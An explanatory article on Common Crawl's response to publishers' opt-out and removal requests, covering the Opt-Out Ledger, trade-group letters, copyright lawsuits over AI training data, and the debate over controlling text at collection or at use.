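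On 4 November 2025, the anti-piracy group BREIN announced that Common Crawl was removing more than two million articles by Dutch news publishers. Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* reports that Common Crawl complied with the removal request. If Common Crawl used the process it described that same day, the articles disappeared from its search tools and should stay out of later crawls, but the old WARC files still contain them.

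Between that reply and early December 2026, Common Crawl published dozens of blog posts, none with a title that mentions removing old pages.

### The opt-out ledger

On 17 September, shortly before The Atlantic's article, Common Crawl (2025) announced a public list of every legal opt-out request it received. It first called the list the Opt-Out Registry and now calls it the Opt-Out Ledger. It explained that many users of the archive did not know about these requests.

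The list includes the BBC, the Guardian, the Financial Times, Reuters, Le Monde and a News/Media Alliance entry that covers more than 900 news websites. It includes only legal requests, so a site that just blocks CCBot in robots.txt may not appear on it.

Common Crawl says it will honor legitimate requests in its crawls, but for anyone who downloads the data, its ledger of owners who asked to be excluded is only a notice. The News/Media Alliance objects that Common Crawl doesn't tell users on the page to avoid the listed owners' content. At most, Common Crawl states that these owners have asked to be excluded from its crawls, which a corpus builder could take to apply only to future snapshots.

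The terms of use do not settle the matter either. On an older help page, Common Crawl told users to respect the terms of the sites it crawls. Longpre and colleagues found that many sites' terms limit crawling or AI use, so this instruction, taken literally, would rule out training on much of the archive.

According to the News/Media Alliance, Common Crawl's current terms require users to bear the cost of legal claims arising from their use of the data, including to train AI systems. The Alliance regards this indemnity clause as an invitation to train on the archive. The clause could also be a precaution, since an indemnity moves legal risk to the user without granting any rights in the text.

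### Letters and lawsuits in 2026

In its letter sent on 29 April 2026, the News/Media Alliance reported that some members had asked for removal more than two and a half years earlier, without success. Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that the group opting out includes 20 publishers, among them CNN, NBC and USA Today.

The Alliance asked Common Crawl to delete publishers' content promptly on request, to state publicly that it does not own the pages and cannot authorise their use, and to give publishers' contact details in the ledger so that users can seek licences. It also wanted the terms of use to prohibit any use of the repository for AI. Such a ban would extend well beyond the publishers' own articles to pages whose owners have no objection to training.

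In June, another US trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. The trade body's lawyers demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting and sharing members' protected content and remove what it already had. They also wrote that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was complying with publishers' instructions, then said much later that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it from doing so.

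If the letters and emails confirm this, they would be better evidence of misleading statements than the presence of old articles in the archive. The lawyers said they were considering whether the statements amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. Common Crawl's director, Skrenta, declined to comment on the letter when Tobitt asked.

Other rights holders have sued companies that use or sell web text. On 21 October 2026, the music publisher Reservoir and two British affiliates sued Anthropic over the lyrics of 853 songs. According to PayAuthors' *Independent publisher Reservoir sues Anthropic over lyrics to 853 songs* (2026), the complaint alleges that Anthropic trained Claude on the lyrics through Common Crawl, the book collection Books3 and The Pile, and that Claude still reproduces them.

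These are allegations, and even if Claude did reproduce the lyrics, it would be difficult to prove which source they came from. Many websites carry popular song lyrics, and The Pile includes its own filtered version of Common Crawl, so the same lyrics could have appeared in a model's training data several times.

Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* describes a case closer to Common Crawl's position. The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers accuse Brave Software of scraping news articles and selling them to AI developers. A ruling could clarify when a supplier is responsible for text that others train on, although Common Crawl gives its text away rather than selling it.

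### How much text the requests cover

Reported cases are poor evidence of the scale of removals. The two million Dutch articles amount to about one in every 150,000 pages in Common Crawl's archive, which it says holds over 300 billion. The articles must be a far larger share of the archive's Dutch news, and a Dutch corpus would lose proportionally more than an English one.

The list attached to the News/Media Alliance's letter includes many small-town papers, but also Allrecipes, Investopedia, Verywell Health and all of Fandom. Fandom is one of the largest sites in the archive, so its entry may cover more of the archive than those of hundreds of local papers combined. Fans write its wikis, so the company requesting removal is often not the author of the text.

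Researchers could measure what the requests change by counting the listed domains' pages in snapshots from before and after each request. They would need to count in the WARC files, because Common Crawl's tools may hide those pages. The count would not measure any effect on models. The closest evidence on that is the Swiss opt-out experiment, in which removing news publishers left average test scores almost unchanged.

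### Control at collection or at use

Publishers want control over collection because they sell the same articles that Common Crawl gives away. Thomas Heldrup of the Rights Alliance argues that AI developers have no incentive to pay for content they can get for free. Piracy Monitor mentions a New York Times licensing deal reportedly worth at least $20 million a year. Digital Content Next says copyright law "is not an opt-out regime", so Common Crawl should need permission before it copies an article, even if the owner has not objected.

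The publishers also question Common Crawl's independence. The News/Media Alliance calculates from tax filings that more than 60% of the money donated in 2024 came from donors with close links to AI companies or data brokers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Common Crawl says that AI companies' donations are a small fraction of its operating needs and that no donor controls what it collects or removes. The two claims about money are compatible for 2024 only if total donations covered a small part of that year's costs.

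In a post on a copyright consultation, Common Crawl argues that the "right to read" should include a "right to mine", so that computers are free to analyse any text people can read. It accepts that copyright should apply when an AI system reproduces a protected book or film for the public, and it says it supports attribution and fair compensation for creators. On this view, the law should regulate what developers do with the text but not its collection. Skrenta told The Atlantic, speaking of publishers' articles, that "you shouldn't have put your content on the internet" if you didn't want it there.

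The argument from reading fits AI developers better than Common Crawl. A developer can say that its model only learned from an article, but Common Crawl copies the article and distributes it, which is Digital Content Next's first objection. Common Crawl's stronger argument is that the same copies serve many other purposes. In its submission to the UK government's copyright consultation, it mentions research on misinformation, public health and disaster response. In Techdirt, Tori Noble makes a broader case for automated access, which journalists and researchers also use to investigate discrimination and find security flaws.

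Mistakes are hard to reverse under either approach. If CCBot never fetches an article and the newspaper later closes, researchers may lose the text for good. If Common Crawl publishes the article, the newspaper cannot recall the copies, even if a court or a new law later supports its objection. Common Crawl has become both a library and a supplier of training data, and how one weighs the two losses depends partly on which role one sees as the main one.

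Control at the point of use also works only if users know what owners want and respect it. Skrenta reported in June 2026 that Common Crawl was helping the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical rules, develop standards for expressing these preferences. The ledger already gives corpus builders part of this information. They could remove the listed domains from every old snapshot with an ordinary URL blocklist, like the one used for RefinedWeb, with little extra effort. But anyone can download the archive, and each user decides whether to remove those domains.
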